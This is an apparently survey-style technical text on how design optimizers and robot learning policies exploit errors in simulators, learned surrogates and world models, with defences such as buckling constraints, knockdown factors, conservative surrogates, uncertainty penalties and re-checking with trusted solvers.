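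The worst-case form doesn't need probabilities, but the engineer still has to choose the set of conditions to design for. A bracket optimized for loads up to 5 degrees from vertical isn't guaranteed to hold at 6 degrees, and the objective doesn't reward strength at that angle. If the engineer widens the set to be safe, the bracket gets heavier, and if the set is wide enough, there may be no affordable design that qualifies.

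All three methods also assume that the simulator computes c or R correctly, unless ξ includes the simulator's errors. Engineers can include an uncertain stiffness or several turbulence models in ξ, but they can't include an effect that nobody has thought of. As with domain randomization, the optimizer can still exploit an omission that every version of the simulator shares.

### Buckling, which small-strain elasticity leaves out

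Buckling is the most important such omission in structural design. Take a steel rod 1 metre long and 10 millimetres square, and press on its ends, which are free to pivot. If the steel yields at 250 megapascals, the rod should carry 25,000 newtons before it is permanently squashed. But a slender rod bows sideways at a much lower load, given by Euler's formula

P = π²EI/L²,

where E is the stiffness of the steel, L the length and I the side to the fourth power divided by 12. For this rod P is about 1,640 newtons. A safety factor of 1.5 on the squashing load would permit 16,700 newtons, ten times what the rod can carry.

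The linear equations also do not penalize slender parts. Replacing the rod with four rods half as wide leaves the total cross-section, and therefore the simulated stiffness, unchanged, but reduces the combined buckling load to a quarter.

A structure optimized only for stiffness can buckle below the load it was designed to carry. In *Optimization of the initial post-buckling response of trusses and frames*, Ferrari and Sigmund (2025) optimized a column three times as tall as it was wide by distributing a limited amount of material among 1,504 possible bars. They modelled it first as a truss, whose bars only stretch and shorten, and then as a frame, whose bars also bend. When they minimized compliance alone, the material gathered in long, thin columns close to the centre line. The frame's compliance was about three-quarters lower than with the material evenly distributed, but its buckling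 load was 95 per cent lower, and it would have buckled at 43 per cent of the load it was optimized to carry.

Engineers can fix most of this by calculating the buckling load and setting a minimum for it. The table gives the results for the truss, with buckling loads as multiples of the design load. For the last column, Ferrari and Sigmund added a sideways push one thousandth as large as the main load and followed the full nonlinear deformation.

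| Truss design | Compliance | Predicted buckling load | Share of predicted load carried |
|---|---|---|---|
| Material spread evenly | 150.8 | 6.9 | Over 100% |
| Stiffness only | 31.5 | 1.1 | Over 100% |
| Buckling load at least 6.9 | 32.1 | 6.9 | 90% |
| Buckling load at least 13.9 | 33.4 | 13.9 | 88% |
| Limits on behaviour after buckling | 37.9 | 25.6 | Over 100% |

Restoring the original buckling load increased compliance by only 2 per cent. The designs with a buckling limit carried 10 to 12 per cent less load than predicted, an error that a safety factor of 1.5 easily covers. The same factor would not have been enough for the column optimized for stiffness alone. These results all come from simulations, though, and a larger sideways push would reduce the loads further.

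### Why optimized structures can be sensitive to small flaws

The shortfall of 10 to 12 per cent comes from imperfection sensitivity, the tendency of small flaws to lower a structure's buckling load. The Dutch engineer Warner Koiter worked out the theory in the 1940s. In the notation of Ferrari and Sigmund, a structure that buckles equally easily to either side and weakens as it does so carries approximately

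λ/λ₁ = 1 − Δ/ξ − bξ²,

where λ is the load, λ₁ the buckling load of the perfect structure, ξ the sideways deflection, Δ the size of the flaw and b the rate of weakening. Setting the derivative with respect to ξ to zero gives ξ³ = Δ/(2b). The highest load the structure can reach is therefore

λ_max/λ₁ = 1 − 3b^(1/3) (Δ/2)^(2/3).

The power of two-thirds makes tiny flaws disproportionately harmful. If b is 1, a flaw of 0.001 reduces the strength by 1.9 per cent and one of 0.01 by 8.8 per cent. Manufacturing that makes flaws a tenth as large therefore still leaves more than a fifth of the loss.

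Optimization can make a structure more sensitive to small imperfections. Suppose a panel stiffened with ribs would buckle as a whole at a load of 120, while the skin between its ribs would buckle at 100. An optimizer moves material from the ribs to the skin until both buckle at 110, which appears to make the panel 10 per cent stronger. But a slight ripple in the skin now softens the panel close to the load at which the whole panel buckles, and the two kinds of buckling can combine to cause collapse well below 110. The British engineer Michael Thompson warned in the early 1970s that optimization could generate instability in this way. Ferrari and Sigmund note that maximizing stiffness tends to produce slender members that reach their critical loads together.

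Designers can include imperfection sensitivity in the optimization to reduce it. Kouhia, Pajunen and Poutala (2016), in *On optimisation of structures under stability constraints*, minimize it together with material cost in a simple example. Ferrari and Sigmund instead limit how the load changes just after buckling. The resulting columns spread material more widely and carried more than their predicted buckling loads, but compliance was 20 per cent higher for the truss and 37 per cent higher for the frame than in the stiffness-only designs.

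This check needs an accurate simulator too. For a simple compressed beam, the load should rise slightly after buckling. Ferrari and Sigmund found that a common way of measuring strain makes the simulated load fall instead, and that refining the mesh doesn't correct the error. An optimizer using that model would reject sound designs.

### Knockdown factors for thin shells

The worst errors of this kind occur in thin-walled cylinders, such as rocket fuel tanks. NASA's *Buckling of Thin-Walled Circular Cylinders* (2020) reports that early test cylinders sometimes buckled at only 10 per cent of the theoretical load, and that nominally identical ones gave widely different results. Engineers had no adequate theory to explain this, so they multiplied the theoretical load by a knockdown factor taken from the low end of the test results.

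For a moderately long, plain metal cylinder of radius r and wall thickness t, compressed along its axis, theory gives a buckling stress of 0.605Et/r. NASA's recommended knockdown factor is

γ = 1 − 0.901(1 − e^(−φ)), where φ = √(r/t)/16.

An aluminium drinks can with a radius of 33 millimetres and a wall 0.1 millimetres thick should in theory support about 270 kilograms. The factor for such a can is 0.39, which reduces that load to 105 kilograms.

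The knockdown factor depends on the design. By NASA's formula, it is 0.58 for a shell whose radius is 100 times its thickness, but 0.22 if the radius is 1,000 times the thickness. Suppose an engineer measured a factor of 0.58 on thick shells and let an optimizer use it for all shells. The simulator would overestimate the strength of the thinnest ones by a factor of 2.6, so a safety factor of 1.5 would not cover the error. If the simulator used the formula instead, the optimizer's score would fall as the walls became more sensitive to imperfections.

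The formula is still limited by the tests behind it. NASA based its factors mainly on about 200 compression tests and 145 bending tests from 1928 to 1960. For unstiffened cylinders made of layered or other direction-dependent materials, the recommendation is based on only 12 cylinders. Optimizers are especially useful for such materials because they can choose the fibre direction in every layer. NASA cites studies by Khot and Venkayya in which laminates optimized for a high buckling load were also more sensitive to imperfections. An optimizer may well therefore move towards designs for which the old factor allows too high a load.

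Two NASA documents from the 1960s recommend different factors, 0.75 and 0.65, for metal cylinders with stiffening ribs. In *Developing the Next Generation Shell Buckling Design Factors and Technologies*, Hilburger traces the difference to different sets of tests but can't explain why two documents that share an author used different sets. The lowest result in the tests for which Hilburger lists values is 0.68, from a report that Hilburger would exclude because of doubts about its quality.

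### NASA's attempt to replace the old factors

In 2007 NASA started a project, led by Hilburger, to derive new factors from detailed simulations and check them by crushing cylinders. In *Test and Analysis of Buckling-Critical Stiffened Metallic Launch Vehicle Cylinders*, Hilburger, Lindell and colleagues describe eight test cylinders 8 feet (2.4 metres) across. The project also tested two full-size cylinders, 27.5 feet across.

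Before one of the smaller tests, a simulation that included the cylinder's measured dents predicted buckling at 554,000 pounds of force. The real cylinder held 647,000 pounds, then lost about half its load as it collapsed. The prediction was 14 per cent too low, which is an error on the safe side.

Hilburger and colleagues looked for the causes by changing one assumption at a time. The skin and ribs were on average 3 to 4 per cent thicker than on the drawings, and correcting both raised the predicted load by 7.8 per cent. Adding the rounded corners where ribs met skin, which the first model ignored, raised it by 4.2 per cent. Using updated measurements of the dents raised it by 4.5 per cent. Including slight unevenness in the end rings lowered it by 1.8 per cent and moved the predicted start of buckling to the weld where buckling had started in the test.

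With all the changes, the prediction was within 1 per cent of the result. This is weaker evidence than a correct forecast because the team chose the changes after seeing that result, although most of them came from measurements of the cylinder. The extra thickness and rounded corners are also examples of hidden reserves. An optimizer using the first model would leave these reserves in place by accident, but one using the refined model could thin the walls until they were gone.

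NASA's current guidance allows engineers to verify a design by simulation if tests have validated the model, with a goal of agreement within 10 per cent, and if the model includes measured or worst-expected imperfections. But engineers can validate the model with tests on one cylinder, and an optimizer can then move to a different one. They therefore have to decide how similar the new design must be to the tested one for those tests to remain valid evidence.

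### When a margin is enough, and what it costs

The errors reported for optimized designs vary widely. When Pimanov and Oseledets recalculated their heat-flow designs on a finer mesh, the compliance rose by at most 15 per cent, so a safety factor of 1.5 would have covered that discretization error. Lipson and Pollack's pusher robot would have needed a factor of 3.6 on distance. No finite factor is large enough for an ideal checkerboard, which has half the stiffness of solid material in the simulator and none in reality. In that case the engineer has to correct the simulator or forbid the pattern, and can then use a safety factor for the smaller errors that remain.

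A larger margin would cover more errors, but it would also add weight, which on a rocket can reduce payload. NASA says that carefully made cylinders often reach 70 to 90 per cent of the theoretical buckling load. For a cylinder with a radius 500 times its wall thickness, the old formula lets designers assume 32 per cent. The buckling load of a plain cylinder is proportional to γt², where γ is the fraction of the theoretical load assumed and t is the wall thickness. A designer who could safely use 70 per cent might therefore make the walls about a third thinner, though this estimate ignores the greater sensitivity of thinner walls to imperfections.

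Caution can also be misplaced. In another of Ferrari and Sigmund's examples, a deep beam clamped at both ends, the standard linear calculation put the buckling load of the starting design at about a quarter of its value in the full nonlinear simulation. A designer who relied on the linear calculation would add unneeded material to prevent buckling.

Reducing an old margin can remove protection against effects that nobody had listed. Hilburger's team recognized early on that the generous knockdown factors might also be protecting rockets against such effects, including local buckling of the skin and uneven heating, so it studied them separately before recommending smaller margins.

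## Learned surrogates in engineering design

A safety factor works only if the simulator's errors have a limit. A neural network's errors may have no limit for designs unlike its training data, but engineers use networks as surrogates for simulators because they are much faster. In *ShapeBench*, a collection of 103 aerodynamic design tasks (Fazliani, Chawla and colleagues, 2026), a full flow simulation of a delta wing takes about 450 processor-hours, while a surrogate takes a tenth of a second on a graphics chip.

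### Fitting the network, then optimizing its prediction

An engineer first runs a trusted solver on a sample of designs. For example, *Quantum-Inspired Evolutionary Optimization for Evaluation-Efficient Rotor Blade Aerodynamic Design* (2026) used 250 rotor blades spread over a space of 45 variables. The training program then adjusts the network's weights w to minimize the average of

(f̂(x; w) − f(x))²

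over the sample. Here f(x) is the solver's score, which stands in for reality, though it can also be a laboratory measurement. To find a better design, the optimizer keeps w fixed and follows the gradient of f̂ with respect to x. *Metadevices that compute* (2026) describes this procedure for optical devices, where it avoids a full simulation at every step.

Training constrains the network's predictions only near the sampled designs. A box-shaped design space with 45 variables has 2⁴⁵ corners, about 35 trillion, so 250 samples leave nearly all of it empty. If every training airfoil is smooth, the data contain no information about the effect of roughness, and the optimizer follows a slope in that direction that is more or less arbitrary.

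Once an optimizer leaves the region covered by the surrogate's training data, there may be nothing to stop it. Sharpe and Hansman (2025) point out in *NeuralFoil* that many common kinds of neural network become linear far from their training examples. A predicted score that is rising there can keep rising at a constant rate without limit.

### A learned flow model that matched a specialized solver

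In *Physical Design using Differentiable Learned Simulators* (2022), Allen, Lopez-Guevara and colleagues trained a network to predict the airflow at 4,158 points around an airfoil. They used the network's gradients to move ten control points to reduce drag at constant lift, then re-scored the finished airfoils with the original solver.

| Method | Drag coefficient | Computing time |
|---|---|---|
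| One learned model | 0.01919 | 21 seconds |
| Five learned models | 0.01898 | 62 seconds |
| DAFoam, a specialized adjoint solver | 0.01902 | 1,021 seconds |

The times aren't strictly comparable, because DAFoam ran on an ordinary workstation and the networks on a graphics processor. Allen and colleagues trained each of the ensemble's five networks on a different part of the data and averaged their gradients. Each additional network lowered the drag by about half a count. The ensemble's lead over DAFoam is only 0.4 counts, so the two performed about equally well.

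The training airfoils were random variations from the same design space, and the optimization constrained the shape, so the search had little room to move outside the training data. A second test was harder because the training data showed water hitting one to four straight segments, while the optimizer had to shape jointed, curved tools to catch or steer water. When tested in the original simulator, the resulting designs scored 4 to 38 per cent better than those from a gradient-free search that had used that simulator throughout. Allen and colleagues suspect that the network had learned local rules of collision, which also apply to new shapes; a network that predicts only a final score does not learn such rules.

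### Designing from a fixed dataset

Sometimes designers have no solver to run, only a file of past results. Kim, Gu and Yuan (2025), in *Offline Model-Based Optimization*, call the exploitation of a surrogate in this setting "objective hacking". *Design-Bench* (2022) collects test problems in which the optimizer can use only such a file, but the benchmark can score any design the optimizer proposes. The table below uses results from Trabucco, Kumar and colleagues (2021), in *Conservative Objective Models for Effective Offline Model-Based Optimization*. Each method proposed 128 designs, and the benchmark's score for the best one is averaged over eight trials.

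| Task | Best design in the file | Gradient ascent, one network | Gradient ascent, lowest prediction in an ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| Body of the "Ant" robot | 0.565 | 0.293 | 0.479 |
| Body of the "D'Kitty" robot | 0.884 | 0.874 | 0.889 |
| Superconducting material | 0.399 | 0.518 | 0.506 |
| Short DNA sequence | 0.439 | 0.977 | 0.984 |

On the Ant task, copying the best design from the dataset would have worked almost twice as well as optimizing. Optimizing worked well on the DNA task, probably because few possible sequences differ much from those in the dataset. There are only 65,536 possible sequences, and the dataset contains about half of them.

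The superconductor result is weaker evidence because the benchmark scores those materials with another learned model. *Conflict-Averse Gradient Optimization of Ensembles for Effective Offline Model-Based Optimization* (2023) explains that several tasks use such a model for scoring. If the scoring model and the surrogate share an error, a design that exploits that error counts as a success.

The mismatch between prediction error and regret suggests that more data of the same kind may not help. *Rethinking Learnability in Offline Data-driven Optimization* (Qian, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reviews a proof about a family of convex functions with values between 0 and 1. A program can learn these functions accurately on average, and an optimizer that knows the function can easily find its minimum. Yet no method can guarantee a value much less than 0.5 above the minimum from any practical number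 of samples.

Qian and colleagues also prove that accuracy along the optimizer's path is enough in some cases, including gradient descent on a convex cost. If the minimum is at x*, convexity gives

f(x) − f(x*) ≤ ∇f(x) · (x − x*).

Suppose the surrogate's gradient is wrong by at most ε at every point on the path, and the path stays within distance D of x*. Using the surrogate's gradient changes the right-hand side by at most εD, so the error worsens the result by at most that much, however wrong the surrogate is elsewhere. But the path depends on the surrogate, so nobody knows beforehand where the surrogate must be accurate.

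Engineers with a solver can check a surrogate's predictions along the search path after the optimization. *Aerodynamic Shape Design Space Exploration with Deep Latent Diffusion Model* (2026) did this for surrogates trained on airfoils generated by different methods. The surrogate that led to the best final airfoil stayed accurate throughout its search, and that airfoil differed only slightly from the starting shape.

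### The same airfoil surrogate, with small and large errors

Sharpe and Hansman built NeuralFoil, a surrogate for Drela's airfoil solver XFoil. They generated 7.9 million cases to train and test the surrogate. Its average drag error is 2 per cent on a difficult test set and 0.37 per cent on an easier one. It also gives each prediction a confidence between 0 and 1, which an optimizer can use as a constraint.

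Fazliani and colleagues optimized airfoils with NeuralFoil and re-evaluated the best ones in XFoil. In *Neural-Surrogate Co-Design of Aerodynamic Shape and Control*, Affinita, Xu and colleagues (2026) used NeuralFoil to design a small glider's wing and flight path together. They ran one landing task with and without the confidence constraint.

| Task | Minimum confidence | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest average drag at six lift values | 0.9 | The best four designs agree with XFoil within 0.5% |
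| Highest ratio of lift to drag at one condition | 0.9 | 360 predicted, 327 in XFoil |
| Same, without constraints | None | 400 to 700 predicted, for meaningless shapes |
| Shortest glider landing | 0.6 | Median error 3.5% |
| Same | None | Median error 13% where XFoil gives an answer |

Without the constraint, the glider's predicted landing penalty was 17 per cent lower, but the upper and lower surfaces of its wing crossed, and XFoil failed at 92 per cent of the conditions near the flight path. With the constraint, the method produced designs that were better when evaluated in XFoil. In a separate task, the average glide lengthened from 24 metres to 60.

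The first three rows of the table use the same physics and the same network, so the differences in error come from what the optimizer maximizes and where it may search. Maximizing a ratio can also magnify errors. If predicted lift is 5 per cent too high and predicted drag is 5 per cent too low, the predicted ratio is 10.5 per cent too high. The gap between 360 and 327 is the size of the overestimate, not the design's shortfall from the best achievable one.

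Other surrogates in the collection failed worse. When Fazliani and colleagues minimized the drag of an aircraft whose wings blend into its body, every method found a stubby shape with a predicted drag coefficient of 0.003 to 0.004, compared with 0.027 for the reference design. After they prohibited stubby wings, the optimizers found designs in a different part of the design space with a predicted drag coefficient of about 0.006 to 0.007, which was still implausible. Optimizing with a car surrogate similarly produced bodies with drooping rears, and no solver was available to check them.

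### Surrogates for light

Recent photonic results are better. *Inductively Scalable, Single-Step Neural Surrogates for Wave-Scattering Inverse Problems* (2026) reports a surrogate-designed beam splitter with 10.55 units of guided power, as calculated with a conventional solver. Optimizing directly with that solver gave 10.24. The surrogate search took 9 seconds and the direct search took 238, not counting the final check. The surrogate's design could perform better because both searches follow local gradients and can end at different designs.

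A surrogate for a linear field equation has another advantage, because a program can check its answer without knowing the right one. Write the discretized Maxwell equations as A E = b, and let Ê be the network's field. The residual is r = b − AÊ, and the error is

E − Ê = A⁻¹r.

The solver in *Accurate and scalable deep Maxwell solvers using multilevel iterative methods* (2025) combines neural networks with iteration. It keeps the residual, which measures how far the computed field is from satisfying Maxwell's equations, below one millionth in each part of the device. Optimizations that used this solver followed nearly the same search path and produced nearly the same devices as those that used a conventional solver. Near a resonance, however, even a small residual can correspond to a large error in the field. A network that predicts only a device's efficiency can't be checked this way, because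 it doesn't output a field from which to compute a residual.

### Training the surrogate to score unfamiliar designs low

Trabucco and colleagues propose conservative objective models, which include the optimizer's likely targets in training. The program takes designs from the file and improves each by 50 steps of gradient ascent on the current surrogate. It then changes the weights to lower the predictions for these optimized designs and raise those for the originals, while still fitting the data. The training loss is

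α [average f̂ over optimized designs − average f̂ over the file] + ½ average (f̂ − y)²,

where y is the recorded score and α sets the strength of the penalty.

Suppose the program could adjust each prediction separately. Let D(x) be a design's share of the file and μ(x) its share of the optimized designs. Setting the derivative to zero gives

f̂(x) = y − α [μ(x)/D(x) − 1].

If a design makes up 1 per cent of the dataset but 5 per cent of the optimized designs, and α is 0.5, its score falls by 2. The scores of designs that the optimizer tends to move away from rise by up to α. In a real network the predictions are linked, so the scores of nearby designs change too.

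In the benchmark, this method beat the best design in the dataset on all seven tasks. Trabucco and colleagues also prove that, with a large enough α and several assumptions about the network, the average prediction for optimized designs is no higher than their average true score. Because this guarantee covers only the average, the surrogate can still badly overrate the design the optimizer chooses.

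If α is too large, the surrogate underrates unfamiliar designs so much that the optimizer stays close to the training data. Dao and Nguyen (2025), in *Incorporating Surrogate Gradient Norm to Improve Offline Optimization Techniques*, instead penalize the surrogate's sharpness during training. This improved results by up to 9.6 per cent, although a smooth surrogate can still be wrong.

### Penalizing disagreement

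An ensemble can flag unfamiliar designs because separately trained networks tend to agree near the training data and disagree farther away. As in robust design optimization, the optimizer can penalize spread, here by subtracting k standard deviations of the predictions from their mean. It can also score each design by its lowest prediction, as in the table of benchmark results.

The method detects only errors that differ between networks. Suppose each network's error has standard deviation σ and any two errors have correlation ρ. The variance of the average error over N networks is

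σ² [ρ + (1 − ρ)/N],

while the variance between the networks is σ²(1 − ρ). With ρ = 0.5, five networks reduce the typical error by 23 per cent, and no number of them could reduce it by more than 29. With ρ = 0.96, the networks' predictions spread by only a fifth of the typical error. Networks with the same structure and similar data are likely to share errors, and an optimizer that penalizes disagreement will favour designs on which they are wrong together. On the Ant task, the ensemble recovered much of the loss but still did worse than the file.

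### Constraining a confidence score

NeuralFoil's confidence is

σ(q − d²), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

Here q is an output of the network and d is the input's distance from the centre of the training data, scaled by how much the data vary in each direction. Far from the data, q changes at most linearly with distance while d² grows quadratically, so the confidence must fall to zero in every direction. An ordinary network's output need not do this.

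This guarantee holds only at large distances. NeuralFoil's network has 25 inputs, so d² averages 25 over the training data and a typical d is 5. A confidence of 0.9 requires q − d² to be at least 2.2. If q grew as 10d in some direction, the confidence would stay above 0.9 until d reached about 9.8, nearly twice the typical distance.

Sharpe and Hansman trained the confidence score to predict whether XFoil would produce an answer, so it can be high where NeuralFoil imitates XFoil badly or where XFoil itself is wrong. In the lift-to-drag task, thin, highly curved airfoils had the highest predicted ratios and the lowest confidence, so the search moved to the edge of the region allowed by the confidence threshold, where NeuralFoil is least reliable.

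Affinita and colleagues apply the constraint only to conditions near those the glider meets in flight, so they do not reject a good wing because of conditions it never encounters. A known physical fact can also serve as a constraint. *Pareto-Optimal Hypersonic Vehicle Design with Canonical-Coordinate Neural Operator Surrogates* (2026) limits the predicted lift at zero angle to exclude shapes on which its surrogate is internally inconsistent.

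### Re-solving and retraining

The most dependable defence is to run the trusted solver on the designs the surrogate ranks highest. An error in the surrogate then can't inflate the final score, although an error in the solver still can. *Quantum-Inspired Evolutionary Optimization for Evaluation-Efficient Rotor Blade Aerodynamic Design* uses its network only to choose starting designs and scores all later designs with the solver. *Differentiable inverse design of short-range order in high-entropy alloys* (2026) optimizes an arrangement of atoms through a surrogate in less than a second, then checks the final arrangement in an independent simulation.

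Engineers can also add the new results to the training data, retrain the surrogate and search again. *From Autonomous Knowledge Generation to Generalizable Property Prediction* (2026) outlines a plan for such a loop for materials that change how they transmit light when a voltage is applied. The program would propose materials within a trusted region and screen them with calculations from basic physics. Researchers would then make and measure the materials that pass, refit the surrogate and update the trusted region.

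Retraining a surrogate on one overrated design usually lowers its scores for similar designs too, so it can remove a whole group of exploits. Retraining can also change predictions for other designs and create new exploits, so each round needs its own check.

Suppose the search finds the surrogate's top-scoring design and the solver confirms its score exactly. The earlier bound then limits the regret to the amount by which the surrogate underestimates the score of the truly best design. Running the solver only on the surrogate's top-scoring designs may never reveal that amount, because an underestimated design may not score high enough to be among them. An engineer can reduce this risk by also running the solver on some designs for which the predictions of an ensemble of surrogates differ.

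Checking a surrogate's best designs in the original simulator needn't take much computing. Fazliani and colleagues trained a surrogate for a combat aircraft on 3,570 simulations, so simulating its best 20 designs would add less than 1 per cent to that number.

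## Robot policies trained inside learned world models

A world model has to predict what happens after every action a robot takes, whereas an airfoil surrogate makes one prediction per design. The world model's errors can therefore grow from step to step, as they do in a contact simulator.

### Training on imagined sequences

To build a world model, engineers record a robot's camera images and commands, then train a network to predict the next images from the current ones and the commands. *GroundedDream* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) uses such a model to improve a policy that already performs a task some of the time, without moving the real robot. Training starts from a real image. The policy outputs a short series of actions, the world model generates a video of the result, and the last frame becomes the policy's next input. When the imagined attempt ends, a separate network classifies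 the video as a success or failure. Reinforcement learning then makes the policy more likely to repeat the actions from successful videos.

The survey *Physical AI* (2026) describes an alternative called DayDreamer, which keeps collecting data on a physical robot and updates the world model along with the policy.

*WoVR* (Jiang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) gives two reasons why errors grow in imagined sequences. The world model predicts from frames it generated, so it builds on its earlier errors. The policy also changes during training, and its actions become less like those in the model's training data. Liu and colleagues give the example of a missed grasp. If the model shows the object rising with the gripper anyway, the policy may go on to carry an object that a real gripper would have left on the table.

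### How one-step errors add up

A result called the simulation lemma limits the damage. Suppose that, for every state and action, the model assigns at most a fraction ε of the probability to the wrong outcomes. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, show that each step then preserves at least 1 − ε of the overlap between the predicted and the real distribution of states. After t steps the overlap is at least (1 − ε)^t. If the robot can earn between 0 and 1 point per step, the model's error on the total for H steps is at most

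H − [1 − (1 − ε)^H]/ε.

For short tasks this is close to the older form of the lemma, εH(H − 1)/2, which grows roughly with the square of the number of steps. If only success at the end counts, the error in the predicted chance of success is at most 1 − (1 − ε)^H. With ε at 1 per cent, the limits are:

| Steps | Error in total reward, older bound | Error in total reward, tight bound | Error in chance of final success |
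|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4.5% of maximum | 4.4% of maximum | 10 points |
| 64 | 32% | 26% | 47 points |
| 500 | 250% | 80% | 99 points |

No error can exceed 100 per cent of the maximum, so the older bound gives no information about the 500-step task.

Real errors can be as large as the bound allows. Suppose a model predicts that a cup never slips from a gripper that has to hold it for 64 steps, but in reality the cup has a 1 per cent chance of slipping at each step. The policy succeeds every time in the model and 53 per cent of the time in reality. The policy that scores best in the model can perform worse in reality than the best available policy by up to twice the error, for the same reason as in the earlier bound on regret. Because the lemma's dependence on task length can't be improved, *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) suggests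 that progress has to come from changing what the model learns to predict well.

Nobody knows ε for a learned model. Tests on recorded data give only an average error, so the error-regret mismatch described earlier can still occur. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives a version of the lemma that uses this average and adds a term for how far the new policy has moved from the behaviour that produced the data. The guarantee therefore weakens as training changes the policy.

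The lemma also counts a tiny displacement as a complete error. A model that always places a cup a tenth of a millimetre from its true position assigns all the probability to the wrong outcome, so ε is 1. In *MOPO*, Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020) give a version that measures distance instead. It requires nearby states to have similar values, which they consider generally impossible to check. Contact can violate this condition, as when a tiny difference in height determines whether the foot clears a stair or hits it.

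### Penalties for uncertain predictions

*World Models* (Ha and Schmidhuber, 2018) reported an early case of agents that did well only in their own learned model. The agents played a video game in which monsters shoot fireballs. A setting called temperature controlled how random the model's predictions were, and at a very low temperature the simulated monsters never fired. Agents trained at that temperature usually earned the perfect score of 2,100 in the model but did worse than random play in the actual game.

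Those agents didn't have to search for the error, because the monsters didn't fire no matter what the agent did. But agents can also find errors by searching. *Recurrent World Models Facilitate Policy Evolution* (2018), the conference version of the work, explains that an agent can easily find a policy that does well in the model but fails in the game, usually because the policy leads to states unlike the training data. Raising the temperature makes such policies harder to find, much as domain randomization does, but if the temperature is too high, the agent can't learn the game at all.

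*World Models for Embodied Intelligence*, a survey (Wang, Cheng et al., 2026), describes shorter imagined sequences as another early remedy. In the example above, shortening the sequence from 64 steps to 10 cuts the possible error in total reward from 26 per cent to 4.4 per cent.

Yu and colleagues gave one of the first systematic answers. Their method, MOPO, learns from a fixed set of recordings and replaces the reward r for taking action a in state s with

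r(s, a) − λu(s, a),

where u is an upper limit on the model's one-step error. The difference between real and imagined reward is a sum, along the imagined path, of the harm each wrong prediction could do. If λ is large enough, the penalty covers every term in that sum, so the penalized score can't exceed the real one. Yu and colleagues prove that the resulting policy is nearly as good as any policy that stays where u is small. That usually includes the policy that produced the recordings.

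The theoretical penalty is severe. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and count for 1 per cent less with each step of delay, λ is 99. A possible error of 1 per cent in one prediction then reduces the reward for that step by 0.99, when the maximum is 1. In practice, Yu and colleagues tuned λ. They also had no true upper limit on the error, so for u they used the largest of the uncertainty estimates that the networks in an ensemble produced for their own predictions. They acknowledge that this estimator "lacks theoretical guarantees", so the proof doesn't cover the version they tested.

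That version still worked well. On 12 sets of recordings from simulated robots, training with the penalty beat the same kind of training without it 11 times. The exception was a set from a hopping robot, where MOPO scored 24, training without the penalty scored 56, and imitating the recordings scored 112. In another test, the recordings showed a four-legged robot running straight ahead, and the new task was to run at an angle of 30 degrees. Training without the penalty scored 14, while MOPO scored 2,531, more than the best recorded run (2,312).

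*Uncertainty-Aware Robotic World Model Makes Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Work* (2025) later adapted this kind of penalty for real robots.

### A box that jumped into the robot's hand

In *Coupled Local and Global World Models for Efficient First Order RL* (2026), Amigo, Khorrambakht and colleagues trained a Unitree G1 humanoid robot to grasp a box by its flexible handle and lift it off a table. They first trained a large world model on data from 16.5 hours of unstructured activity on the real robot. The policy then learned the task from scratch inside that model, without imitation learning.

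In one exploit of the learned world model, the robot moved its hand into a lifting pose and the box jumped into its grasp, probably because the box was already in the hand in most recordings of that pose. In another, the hand stayed at a distance while an "invisible force" pulled the box towards it.

The team ran these policies on the real robot, where taking a lifting pose doesn't make a box appear. The recordings showed the real outcomes of actions that the model had predicted incorrectly. The team retrained the model on them, searched for a new policy and repeated the process. Each of the seven rounds added between 0.19 and 1 hour of data, for a total of 4.4 of the final 20.9 hours. People also explored the world model through a virtual-reality headset to look for situations it predicted badly.

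The final policy lifted the real box in 8 of 10 trials. Policies for two other robots each succeeded in 9 of 10: an arm that pushed a T-shaped block into position, and a four-legged robot that pushed a cube into a goal. A policy that imitated demonstrations lifted the box in 7 of 10 trials, and ten trials are too few to show that the final policy is better. A policy trained in the same repaired world model with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning method, lifted the box only once in ten trials, so repairing the model doesn't guarantee a working policy.

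Amigo and colleagues also sampled several predictions for the same actions and compared their spread with the actual error. The spread was 0.67 times the error for the large model and 0.28 times for a smaller one, so a penalty based on spread would have understated the errors of both, especially the smaller model. The smaller model failed in every hardware trial when it replaced the large one.

### Limiting and scoring hallucinations

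Jiang and colleagues use "hallucination" for a systematic mismatch between imagined and real outcomes, such as an imagined grasp that fails on the robot. Their system, WoVR, trains vision-language-action models, which are policies that turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. It limits hallucination in three ways. The world model always receives the first real frame along with its latest generated ones, which keeps the scene from drifting. Some imagined attempts start just before a critical moment, such as a grasp, so the model has fewer steps to predict. Partway through training, the team also retrains the world model on recordings of the improved policy in action.

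They tested these measures on LIBERO, a benchmark of simulated tabletop tasks that stood in for reality. The table gives average success on two groups of tasks.

| Data for the world model | Start of imagined attempts | Success |
|---|---|---|
| None (original policy) | – | 50.0% |
| 1,500 recordings of the original policy | Some near critical moments | 75.8% |
| 2,500 recordings of the original policy | Some near critical moments | 77.5% |
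| 1,500 of the original, 1,000 of the improved policy | Beginning of the task | 79.7% |
| 1,500 of the original, 1,000 of the improved policy | Some near critical moments | 82.5% |

Another 1,000 recordings of the original policy added 1.7 points, while the same number from the improved policy added 6.7. Data are more useful when they cover the situations that the improved policy encounters. Before the retraining, success inside the world model could keep rising while success on the benchmark lagged behind. Afterwards the gap narrowed.

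*HaWMPO* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) instead trains a detector to give each short stretch of imagined video a hallucination score H between 0 and 1. It then multiplies the reward by 1 − αH, where α sets the strength of the penalty. On 50 stretches of video that people had labelled, the detector scored a hallucinated stretch higher than one without hallucination 94 per cent of the time. A standard measure of image quality ranked such pairs correctly only 31 per cent of the time, which is worse than guessing, so a sharp picture is not evidence of correct physics.

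With α at 0.3, training with the detector raised success from 69.2 to 77.2 per cent on one group of LIBERO tasks and from 49.6 to 52.2 on another, but lowered it from 64.0 to 61.6 on a third. Setting α to 1 raised success on the third group to 66.2, though Chen and colleagues found that value by trying several. At 0.3, even a stretch with the highest possible hallucination score keeps 70 per cent of its reward, so a hallucinated success still receives more reward than an accurately simulated failure. The detector is also a learned model, and training could steer a policy towards hallucinations the detector misses.

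Ordinary training weights every part of the image equally, so the small area where fingers touch an object has little influence on what the world model learns. Liu and colleagues added a second network that compares several consecutive stretches of generated video with recordings of the same actions, and trained the world model to reduce the difference.

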